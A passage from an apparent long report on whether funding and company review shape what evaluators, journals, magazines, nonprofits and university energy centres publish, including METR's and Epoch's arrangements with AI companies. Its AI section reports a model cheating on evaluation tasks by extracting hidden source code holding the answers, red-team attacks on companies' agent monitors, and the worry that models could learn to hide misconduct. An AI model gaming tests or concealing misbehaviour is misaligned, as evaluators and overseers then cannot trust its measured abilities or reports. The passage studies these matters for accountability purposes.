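√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. Even if both sets are equally hard, a gap of up to about 13 points could easily be luck. The 50 problems would expose heavy training on the solutions, but not a slight advantage.

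Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public. It still works for OpenAI. In 2026, OpenAI commissioned Epoch to audit FrontierMath's data and to produce a tool for checking answers to a newer set, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Both commissions appear on Epoch's list of funders. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot of the newer set.

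### Who can block a report?

An evaluator has good reason to let a company check a draft for secrets, since a report that explained exactly how the company monitors its AI agents could help somebody evade the monitoring. But OpenAI's contracts with testers, which it has published in part, go further. Testers must submit research for written approval before publishing it, and their own results from an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy can catch real mistakes, but a company may also regard a conclusion it dislikes as inaccurate.

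METR's terms have varied from one project to the next.

| METR publication | What the company could do | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the text before publication | METR removed some details and longer extracts from the model's reasoning |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave silently, but could not veto the report | METR removed some supporting detail and made minor edits |
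| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Anthropic could veto the whole review | No redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol report, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text | No changes to conclusions or tone |

Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts to the GPT-5 report and said that none of them affected its conclusions or tone. One cut removed details of an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the model that OpenAI had answered. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), those answers had made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Readers therefore got METR's full conclusion but only part of the evidence for it, which made the conclusion harder to check.

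METR sent the companies a draft of the Frontier Risk Report a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It disclosed a redaction to readers only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a regulator or a large customer might want those most.

In June 2026 METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report on a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it had for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

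METR also restricts what its staff say. Under its confidentiality policy, which it has published in part, they should comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. Outside official statements, they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that a certain company has nothing close to some capability. The policy makes sense, because even a casual remark from someone who has tested an unreleased model can reveal confidential information. But it means some of the best-informed people outside the companies can't speak freely about them.

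A simple test of whether a company is protecting secrets or controlling conclusions is whether it can block a sentence without claiming that the sentence reveals something confidential. Anthropic could do so in METR's review of its February risk report. In future reviews, METR wants to limit companies to redactions and to be able to tell readers when they make one. That would help, though some findings are themselves confidential, such as a flaw in a company's security. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report, so at least someone outside the company knew what the public could not see.

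### Criticism that the companies let through

Anthropic argued in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero. Five employees initially gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR thought these conversations could have nudged people towards lower estimates, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard.

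Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model had reached the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment mainly on its own tests and the model's months of public use.

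Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but didn't. METR also published two versions of the review, one assessing Anthropic's report as it stood and one taking into account the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Readers can still see what METR objected to after Anthropic has fixed it.

OpenAI likewise approved an unflattering report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and normally estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR trusted neither figure. Because its own measurements had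 failed, METR had to rely partly on test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of others, and it disclosed this.

METR also found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed such behaviour and reported it. METR argued that a better-behaved model might be more worrying, since it could have learned to hide its misconduct. The argument is reasonable, but it lets a company take some credit whether its models behave well or badly.

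In March and October 2026, METR reported weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking each company's system. A researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, joined the attack on OpenAI's system.

These cases are good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI will tolerate embarrassing findings from an evaluator they have given access, but weaker evidence that they would tolerate findings that cost them a lot of money. METR told Anthropic that its argument was poor but its conclusion was right, and did not tell OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. A company might be less tolerant if an evaluator concluded that its new model was too dangerous to release.

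Readers also see only the published reports. Suppose evaluators carry out 20 assessments, five of which are damning, and companies block publication of three of those. The public sees 17 reports, of which two, or 12%, are damning, while the share among all 20 assessments is 25%. Every evaluator could still truthfully say that companies had not altered its conclusions in any report it published.

Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the February report. This made a veto harder to hide, because people would have asked why if the review had never appeared. The silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report made a veto easier to hide.

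Who requests a review also matters. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August report but had not. METR reviewed two sections of that report in October and November anyway. Reviewers chosen by the trust would have less reason to please Anthropic's executives.

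## In medicine and nutrition, do statements that the funder had no role hold up?

When METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, readers can't check this because they can't see the earlier drafts. Medical researchers publish similar statements about drug companies, and outsiders can sometimes check those. Before a clinical trial starts, its organisers write a protocol, a plan for running the trial that often specifies who will analyse the data and what the company may do with the results. An ethics committee has to approve the protocol, and some journals ask for a copy. Anyone who obtains it can compare it with the published paper's statement about the funder.

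Medicine also has far more studies to compare than journalism or AI testing. Most trial reports declare who paid, and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough for researchers to combine their results. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s, covering many thousands of trials.

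### The size of the funding effect

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the international medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion about it. If 50 of 100 studies with other sponsors reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of 100 company-sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings about harms, too few to show whether sponsorship affects those findings.

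The effect looks much larger when two companies' drugs compete directly. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another statin or a different kind of drug. The test drug was the statin, or the newer statin if there were two. Among the 95 trials that industry funded, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times as high when its own maker had paid as when another company had. The odds of a conclusion favouring it were about 35 times as high.

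An odds ratio compares two sets of odds, and the odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the test drug has a 20% chance of winning when another company pays. Its odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 20 raises them to 5, which is the same as a chance of

5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 83%.

So results would favor the drug about four times as often, not 20 times. The estimate is also rough, since the data are compatible with any odds ratio between about 4 and 93.

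Across all 192 trials, Bero and colleagues found no significant difference between industry-funded trials and the rest. One likely reason is that makers of newer and older drugs favor opposite results, so their biases partly cancel out when researchers group all company funding together. A study of AI podcasts could miss a real effect in the same way if it grouped Google's sponsorship with OpenAI's.

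Food research shows a similar pattern, though on thinner evidence. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, collected 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the researchers judged each article's conclusions without knowing who had paid for it, and a third classified the funders without seeing the conclusions. The odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high in articles paid for entirely by industry as in articles with no industry money, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 46.

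In experiments where people consumed a drink or one of its ingredients, none of the studies funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37% of those with no industry money. But there were only 35 such experiments, and industry alone paid for 16 of them, according to *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007). Nearly half of the 206 articles did not declare any funding, so Lesser and colleagues had to leave them out of the comparison.

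### How a sponsor can win without false data

A company can produce figures like these without faking data, by choosing a weak comparison for its drug. According to a 2006 overview of clinical trials cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, most industry-funded trials tested the company's drug against a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can correctly show that a new painkiller works better than a sugar pill, but doctors want to know whether it works better than the cheap painkiller they already prescribe.

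What a trial measures also matters. All but three of the 192 statin trials, whoever paid for them, measured stand-ins such as cholesterol levels instead of heart attacks, strokes or deaths. A company whose drug lowers cholesterol has little reason to pay for a longer trial that might find the drug doesn't reduce deaths.

Companies can also benefit from stopping a trial when its early results look good. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, obtained documents for 42 Danish trials with industry involvement. In 23 of them, the company could stop the trial early for any reason. Early results vary by chance, so a company that can see them and stops at a high point will overestimate the treatment's effect. Paludan-Müller and colleagues cite a review in which trials stopped early because the treatment seemed to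 work overestimated its effect by 29%.

A company may then decide not to publish. If it ran 40 sound trials of a drug that does nothing, about one would show a statistically significant benefit by luck, and the company could publish only that one. The evidence on how often companies leave trials unpublished is mixed. Some studies have found that industry trials are less likely to be published. But *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) found articles for 60% of company-sponsored trials and the same share of trials that academic investigators sponsored with some help from industry. Among the German trials covered by *How Much Participant Outcome Data Is Missing from Sight*, published trials were more likely than unpublished ones to have commercial funding. Companies may still be more selective than academics about which trials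 they leave unpublished.

Authors can also overstate a modest result. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for reporting medical research, cites a study of trials that found a similar pattern. Authors were much more likely to recommend the experimental drug when their trial had for-profit funding (odds ratio 5.3), even after the researchers accounted for how well the drug had worked.

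Food companies also influence which topics researchers study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of them looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, and 10% at highly processed food.

A company could pick the topic, the comparison drug and the outcome to measure, then leave the researchers alone, and truthfully say it had no role in the analysis or the writing.

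### Comparing the papers with the protocols

A statement that the funder had no role would still be useful if it were true. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that industry-funded trials exaggerated the effects of treatments by 5% on average, a difference that could be due to chance. In trials where the funder probably had a strong influence on the design, analysis or reporting, the exaggeration was 12%, which was unlikely to be due to chance. If a drug really cut the odds of a heart attack by 20%, such a trial would typically show a cut of about 30%.

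The Lancet, a leading medical journal, has required authors to submit their trial protocols since 2002. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, used these protocols to check 81 trials published in the journal in 2008 and 2009 that companies had paid for in full. In 69 of them, the company or a contractor it hired had taken part in handling or analysing the data, while the other 12 looked independent.

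In 11 of the 69 trials, the protocol and the paper differed on who analysed the data. Only four of these differences made the trial look more independent than planned, because the protocol gave the analysis to the company or its contractor alone but the paper credited academics with some or all of it. In five others, the documents differed on whether the company or the contractor did the work, and in two, the paper disclosed more company involvement than the protocol had. Three trials had discrepancies about publication. In one, company employees were to be co-authors under the protocol, but the paper did not identify any.

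The record was worse for the 12 trials that looked independent. In four of them, the paper stated that the sponsor was not involved in writing it, but the protocol gave the sponsor a role. Two of these protocols let the sponsor review the manuscript, one required the sponsor's approval, and one involved the sponsor in the writing.

Those four statements may have been true. A protocol is a plan, and a company with the right to review a manuscript may never have asked to see it. "Not involved in writing" could be literally true of a company that read the finished draft and approved it, but most readers would take the phrase to mean the company had no say.

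In an earlier study of trials from the same journal and years, Lundh and colleagues found that all the academic authors in industry-sponsored trials declared full access to the data, but some may have had only limited access to the raw data. Academics who took part in the analysis often only checked the tables in a report of the results.

#### Claims of freedom to publish

In a larger test, Kasenda and colleagues examined 647 protocols of trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. For 268 published trials, they could compare the rights over publication that the protocol gave the company with what appeared in the article.

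| What the article told readers | Articles | Protocols that let the company review or block publication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about publication rights | 197 | 177 (90%) |
| The company had such a right | 46 | 45 (98%) |
| There were no constraints | 25 | 18 (72%) |

Authors who admitted a constraint were almost always right, but trial protocols contradicted 18 of the 25 claims that there were no constraints. Still, trials whose authors made that claim were more likely to have an unconstrained protocol (28%, compared with 10% of all 268 trials).

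The table may make the authors look worse than they were. Kasenda and colleagues counted rights to comment and rights to block together, because many protocols were too vague to tell the two apart. They also saw protocols rather than contracts, and did not ask whether companies had used their rights.

The Danish documents help with the first of these problems. In 13 of the 42 trials that Paludan-Müller and colleagues studied, the investigators had to comply with the company's comments on a paper. In another 14, the company could comment, but the investigators could ignore the comments. A right to comment therefore gives the company control over the text only when the investigators have to comply.

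Companies have commonly had rights to restrict publication of the trials they sponsor for a long time. In a 2006 study described by Kasenda and colleagues, Gøtzsche and colleagues looked at 44 company-sponsored Danish trials from the mid-1990s. Forty of the protocols restricted publication, and none of the resulting articles mentioned the restrictions. In half of the trials, the company could have prevented publication entirely. Restrictions also appeared in 41 of 44 protocols from 2004, and Paludan-Müller and colleagues found them in 29 of 32 fully company-sponsored trials from 2012 and 2013. None of the patient consent forms in that last group mentioned them, although many people join trials partly to help others and might care whether a company can delay the results.

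Authors also get simple disclosures wrong. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 200 trials published in 2015, of which 54 reported only non-profit funding. The reviewers found that 26 of those 54 had undisclosed support from a for-profit organisation. Some of this support may have been free drugs or equipment, which researchers don't always think of as funding.

### What academic authors say about the companies

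*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the lead academic author on each of 200 recent trials that were fully funded by industry and published in leading medical journals. Eighty responded, and most of them had found the collaboration beneficial. Nine reported disagreements with the company, mostly over the design or reporting of the trial, and three said the company had delayed publication. Ten described a company or contractor employee who had worked on the analysis or the report but whom the paper did not name.

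The survey could not reach academics whose trials a company had kept from being published, and 165 of the 200 lead authors had other financial ties to the company that funded their trial. For both reasons, the survey probably understates the friction between academics and companies, though academics with a grievance may also have been more eager to reply.

Rasmussen and colleagues classified only eight of the 200 trials as independent of the company at every stage. The papers on 10 trials stated that the funder had no role in the data analysis but left it unclear who else had taken part. Drug companies often hire contract research organisations to run their trials, and one of these firms could have done the analysis. The statement would then be true, even though the company had chosen and paid the analyst.

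Finding out who wrote a paper can be just as hard. *Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials* covers 44 Danish trials from 1994 and 1995. No protocol stated that the doctors running the trial would write the manuscript, and no paper stated that they had.

Some problems came to light only through other documents. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites research on internal company papers about gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, as evidence that published trial reports differed from the trials' protocols. Lundh and colleagues point to a major trial of the painkiller rofecoxib, whose report left out some heart attacks among patients taking the drug. The STROBE guideline also cites studies of how tobacco and telecommunications companies influenced the research they paid for.

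### A correction about a vegan diet

Campaign groups fund health research too. In November 2020, JAMA Network Open published a trial of a low-fat vegan diet in overweight adults. Its funder was the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a US nonprofit that promotes plant-based diets.

Less than six weeks later, the journal updated the statement about the funder's role (*Clarification of Role of Funder Statement*, 2021). The new version names three committee employees who helped design and run the study, analyse the data, prepare the paper and decide to submit it. It adds that the committee's research team "had full autonomy in all aspects of the study".

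The first part is a good disclosure, because readers can see exactly which employees did what. The claim of autonomy is harder to interpret, because the researchers worked for the funder. They may well have worked without interference, but a selection effect is still likely, since people who choose to work for such an organisation probably share its aims.

Hopewell and colleagues note that funders outside industry have also unduly influenced trials whose results they cared about, but that researchers have studied this much less. The medical evidence therefore can't show whether campaign groups distort research more or less than companies do. This gap matters to readers of work paid for by groups that warn about AI.

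### In defence of sponsored trials

Sponsored trials do well on the usual measures of quality. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, how well they followed up patients or whether they reported all their outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who was getting which treatment (blinding). *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* compared 509 trials in three leading journals and found no significant difference by funder in the number of patients or the use of outcomes that matter directly to patients.

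The better blinding in sponsored trials is a point in the companies' favour, but it makes the funding effect harder to explain. Among the statin trials, those with good blinding were less likely to favour the test drug, so better blinding should have made the results of sponsored studies less favourable. Cochrane concluded that industry bias must come from something the standard checks don't measure. The choice of comparison drug is an obvious candidate, because even a perfectly blinded trial can compare the sponsor's drug with one it is bound to beat.

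Perhaps companies back better drugs. Hopewell and colleagues cite a median cost of $21.4 million for a drug company's phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. A company would be foolish to spend that much on a drug it expected to fail, whereas a government might pay to test an old, cheap drug that probably doesn't work. Sponsored trials would then have better results even if every researcher were unbiased.

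That explanation works well for trials against a placebo but less well for trials that compare rival drugs. Bero and colleagues recount an earlier study of antipsychotics in which trials of the same drugs reached contradictory conclusions depending on which company had paid. Both results could be accurate if each drug did better under conditions its maker chose, such as a certain dose or group of patients. But a doctor who read only one of the trials would still be misled about which drug to prescribe.

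The effect may also vary between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery. Five found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not. Nine of the 11 did not search for trials systematically, so they aren't strong evidence either way.

Another defence is that every researcher has biases, with or without a sponsor. Lesser and colleagues accept this, but argue that personal biases tend to cancel out over time because some scientists build careers on a theory and others on refuting it, whereas a company's money pushes in the same direction year after year. Their argument applies equally to a campaign group that keeps funding research in support of its cause.

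### What authors now have to report

Medical editors and researchers have responded by asking authors for more detail. CONSORT is a guideline for reports of randomised trials, and many journals endorse it. Its 2025 version asks authors to report:

- all funding and other support, including free drugs, equipment and help with statistics or writing;
- what the funder did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of the trial, or that it had no direct involvement;
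- whether the funder had the final say on any of these, and what anyone did to limit its influence;
- the authors' own financial and other conflicts of interest.

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a companion guideline for trial protocols, calls for much the same information before the trial begins. It also calls for the protocol to disclose any restrictions on publication and whether the funder may review or comment on the manuscript. An author who followed both guidelines could not describe a company that had to approve the paper only as "not involved in writing".

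Under CONSORT, authors should also tell readers where to find the protocol. Lundh and colleagues needed copies of protocols from The Lancet to compare them with the published papers, and Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to use freedom of information requests and sign confidentiality agreements to get theirs. If authors comply, any reader could make the same comparison in an afternoon. Listeners to a sponsored AI podcast have no similar document to check, because nobody files the advertising contract with an ethics committee.

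Compliance has been patchy. SPIRIT appeared in 2013, but in two samples of protocols from 2016, only 61% and 39% described the role of the sponsor and funder. In published papers, disclosure has improved from a low level. Among the industry-funded statin trials, from 1999 to 2005, 21% disclosed what the sponsor had done. In two more recent samples of funded studies, the shares were 57% and 59%, according to *Conflict of interest in the peer review process* (2023), though most of those studies had no company funding.

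Both guidelines cover what authors report, not what sponsors may do, so a doctor who reads that a company analysed its own data still has to decide how much to trust the result. The medical journal JAMA went further and required academics to analyse the data from industry trials independently. Lundh and colleagues report that JAMA then published fewer industry trials, and they warn that such a rule is likely to cost a journal money because journals earn revenue from reprints of these trials.

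## Do advertisers and donors change what news outlets, nonprofits and research centres say?

Magazines that sell advertising have a reason to please their advertisers, much as medical journals that sell reprints have a reason to please drug companies. Magazines, newspapers and charities are also more like AI podcasts and campaign groups than drug trials are. Economists have compared what these organisations published with who had recently paid them.

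### Mutual funds and the magazines that recommend them

In 1996 the US magazine Kiplinger's Personal Finance printed statements from editors at several personal finance publications that advertisers did not influence what they published. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) tested this claim on recommendations of mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it.

Researchers can test whether advertising affects coverage by looking at investment funds, because their past returns and fees are on record. They can compare two funds that look alike on paper and check whether the one from a company that advertises in the publication gets more praise. This is harder to test with cars, because a magazine that praises an advertiser's cars may simply like that sort of car.

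Reuter and Zitzewitz collected mentions of funds between 1997 and 2002 in three magazines (Money, Kiplinger's and SmartMoney) and in one column each from the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. In an average year, 84% of the fund companies that had recently spent more than $1 million on advertising in Money had at least one fund on its annual list of 100 recommendations, compared with 7% of companies that had not advertised there. Much of that gap arises because big advertisers run more funds. An individual fund's chance of making the list was 3.0% if its company advertised heavily and 1.3% if its company did not advertise.

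Better funds may also advertise more. Even Consumer Reports, which takes no advertising, tended to recommend funds from companies that advertised heavily elsewhere. Reuter and Zitzewitz controlled for each fund's returns, fees, size and independent rating, and for its company's total advertising spending. All three magazines still favoured companies that advertised in their own pages. At Kiplinger's, a typical fund had a 0.08% chance of a favourable mention in a given month. An extra $1 million of advertising there was associated with a rise of 0.1 percentage points, which more than doubled that chance. By the same estimates, eight or nine of the funds on Money's list were included because of advertising, as were nearly a quarter of the funds that Kiplinger's and SmartMoney recommended.

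The two newspapers showed no such link.

| Publication | Fund advertising per year | Share of its advertising revenue | More favourable mentions for its advertisers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | $48.5 million | 3.8% | No |
| New York Times | $14.0 million | 1.1% | No |
| Money | $22.1 million | 15% | Yes |
| SmartMoney | $8.7 million | 16% | Yes |
| Kiplinger's | $12.2 million | 28% | Yes |

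The Journal took the most money from fund companies, so the amount can't explain the difference. The share of revenue that came from those companies fits well, but five publications are too few to be sure. The Journal's column mostly reported news about funds, good and bad, and the Times column profiled one fund at a time, so both had fewer chances to favour advertisers. Reuter and Zitzewitz also suggest that the newspapers had more reputation to lose, and that journalists who don't mind favouring advertisers may end up at publications that reward it.

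Reuter and Zitzewitz conclude that fund companies' advertising probably caused magazines' favourable mentions of their funds, though they accept that they can't prove it. The main rival explanation is that companies advertise where readers already like their funds, and magazines write about what their readers like. But readers with a strong interest in a fund would want to hear bad news about it too, and at Kiplinger's and SmartMoney, advertising went with more praise but not more criticism. Companies that started advertising in Money in the six months before its annual list came out were also more likely to appear on it than those that did not.

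The editors may have believed their denials. A former reporter at one of the magazines said staff searched a database for suitable funds, then chose among them partly by which had senior people available to quote. Large advertisers visiting the magazine's offices on business made a point of meeting reporters. A reporter could therefore pick an advertiser's fund because its manager returned calls, without thinking about advertising.

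Favouring advertisers' funds did readers little harm, because those funds did about as well as the ones they displaced. The magazines' larger fault was to put too much weight on past returns and too little on fees. Reuter and Zitzewitz calculate that Kiplinger's and SmartMoney would have served readers better by just listing the cheapest funds of each type. Such a list would be dull to read, because it would change little from month to month, and it would make advertising less worthwhile for expensive funds. One former reporter admitted in Fortune to recommending exciting funds at work while privately choosing "sensible index funds". If the magazines ignored fees partly to suit the fund industry, they favoured all their advertisers, and this bias would not show up in a comparison between advertisers and non-advertisers.

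### Car makers and safety recalls

It is unclear whether the magazines spared their advertisers criticism. Car safety recalls are a better test of whether advertisers can keep bad news out, because readers want to know about dangerous cars and the makers would prefer less publicity. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) compared US newspapers' coverage of recalls between 2000 and 2014 with each car maker's advertising in those papers. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years.

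Readers' tastes are unlikely to explain this. A car maker probably advertises most where it sells most, and people who own its cars have the most reason to read about a recall, so their interest should increase coverage in those places. A more plausible explanation is that regular advertisers had less serious recalls. Comparing how different papers covered the same recall accounts for that possibility.

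The results of both studies fit better with differences in how much publications depend on the advertiser than with newspapers being more principled than magazines. The Times and the Journal got less than 4% of their advertising revenue from mutual funds, whereas many local papers have long relied heavily on car advertising.

### Donations and comments on regulations

US federal agencies have to publish most proposed rules and consider public comments before finalising them. Companies and charities both comment, and the charities' views may carry extra weight because they have no profits at stake. In 2010, for example, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to widen access to housing and credit. A year later both objected to a proposed rule on mortgages, arguing that it would stop some people from getting home loans. Even if the institute sincerely believed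 this, its comment would still have helped the bank.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 by 892 large companies and about 11,000 nonprofits with tax records of donations by the companies' charitable foundations. In any given year, the chance that a given company and nonprofit would comment on the same rule was 0.175%. It was 76% higher if the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money in that year or the year before.

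A drug company and the medical charities it funds would probably comment on some of the same health rules even if the money had no influence. To remove the effect of these lasting shared interests, Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time. The 76% is therefore the difference between years with a recent donation and years without one. The increase was 46% after they also allowed for each organisation being busier in some years than others. In that stricter comparison, donations made the year after a comment showed no link, which suggests that companies were not simply rewarding nonprofits that had already helped them.

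#### Speaking up or changing position?

The evidence that donations changed the content of the comments is much weaker. Bertrand and colleagues found that a recent donation raised the similarity in wording between comments from the same company and nonprofit by 6% of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The result is also statistically weak, since it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

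The researchers also checked whether grantees were using a donor's vocabulary to argue against the donor. They compared how negative the grantee's and donor's comments were and found no sign that grantees took the opposite side. But a donation didn't bring the tone of the comments closer together either. On this evidence, a company's money makes a nonprofit more likely to speak up on the company's issues, but it's unclear whether the money changes what the nonprofit says.

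A selection effect could still explain the timing. A company might donate to a charity that already agrees with it about a coming rule, to help the charity pay for the work of commenting. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies usually target donations so precisely, but they can't rule it out. They argue that the donations could mislead regulators either way. An official who hears the same argument from a bank and a housing charity may count them as two independent opinions, and may never hear from a charity that disagreed with the bank and got no grant.

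Grantees' comments seem to help their donors. When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment, by 16% of a standard deviation. At agencies that usually name commenters, officials also cited the company about a third more often in these cases. These comparisons accounted for the company's spending on lobbying the agency, but not for every private meeting or phone call.

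#### Cases of pressure

Some documented cases leave less doubt about influence. Bertrand and colleagues report that the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the branch copied comments from the company's lobbying materials and filed them in support of the company. The branch's director later said it had been clear that the group had to support the utilities' position to get the money. In Missouri, the coal company Peabody stopped funding an NAACP branch that had criticised coal, explaining, "We only give money to our friends".

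When AT&T tried to buy its competitor T-Mobile, groups funded by its foundation, including a homeless shelter in Louisiana, wrote to the regulator in support. None mentioned AT&T's money. GLAAD, a gay rights group, also backed the deal, and its president and six board members resigned after the funding became public.

Cases like these come to light through leaks, lawsuits and reporters, so they can't show how common such pressure is. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues estimated that 6.3% of giving by large US companies' foundations may be politically motivated. That is a small share, but it was two and a half times what companies gave through their political action committees.

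### Energy centres and natural gas

Oil and gas companies pay for university centres that advise governments on energy. MIT's Energy Initiative has raised more than $1 billion since 2006, about 45% of it from such companies, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*.

*Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) studied 26 university energy centres in the US, the UK and Canada. It used a program called VADER to score the tone of about 1.2 million sentences that mention particular energy sources. Centres that relied heavily on fossil fuel money wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewables, and were as positive about gas as the industry's trade association. Centres that relied less on fossil fuel money were more positive about solar and hydropower than about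 gas. The fossil-funded centres also used a warmer tone when they named a company that funded them.

Jason Bordoff, who directs one of the centres in the study, at Columbia University, and his colleague Geoffrey Heal wrote a rebuttal, *Comments on Almond et al.* (2025). They point out that VADER scores the tone of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. It gives a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." They had ChatGPT rate the attitude to gas in 1,556 sentences from the Columbia centre, and it rated 24% as positive, compared with VADER's 68%. About a third of these "sentences" were scraps of tables, headings and references. A list of footnotes received the second-highest score of any Columbia passage.

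Bordoff has an obvious interest in the outcome, but his examples convincingly show that VADER is a poor measure of attitudes to gas. They don't explain why centres with different funders got different scores, because VADER would make similar mistakes with every centre's reports, and Bordoff and Heal used ChatGPT only on Columbia's.

Their stronger objection is that the centres differ in subject matter as well as funding. Many of those with less fossil fuel money study climate change and sustainability, while Columbia's also writes about markets and geopolitics. A report on Russia cutting off gas to Europe will discuss gas differently from a report on emissions, regardless of who funded them. The less dependent centres were also more positive about oil than the fossil-funded ones were. Funder influence doesn't easily explain this, since most of the companies earn more from oil than from gas.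 The less dependent centres were also more positive about gas than about wind power, a result that Almond, Du and Papp left out of their summary.

Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, note that Almond and his co-authors acknowledge having no causal evidence. A more convincing study would follow the same centre before and after a large gift, much as Bertrand and colleagues followed pairs of companies and nonprofits. That would require the dates and sizes of gifts, which few centres publish. The centres at MIT, Columbia and Stanford named the funders in only 23% of the reports they published between 2009 and 2020.

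Bordoff and Heal's *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (2025) says that the gifts the Columbia centre receives are for general use and that the centre decides how to spend them. This prevents a donor from ordering a particular report, but the centre may still want the donor to give again. Better evidence may take time. Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy* reports that six researchers reviewed thousands of articles on industry funding of research and found only a handful about oil and gas companies.

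### How much of this applies to AI?

None of these studies covers podcasts or online creators. The personal finance magazines are the closest match for a sponsored AI podcast, and their results suggest that having many sponsors offers limited protection. Kiplinger's took $12.2 million a year from fund companies, or 28% of its advertising revenue, so the total was about $44 million. An extra $1 million from one company was only 2.3% of that total, yet it was associated with more than double the chance of a favourable mention.

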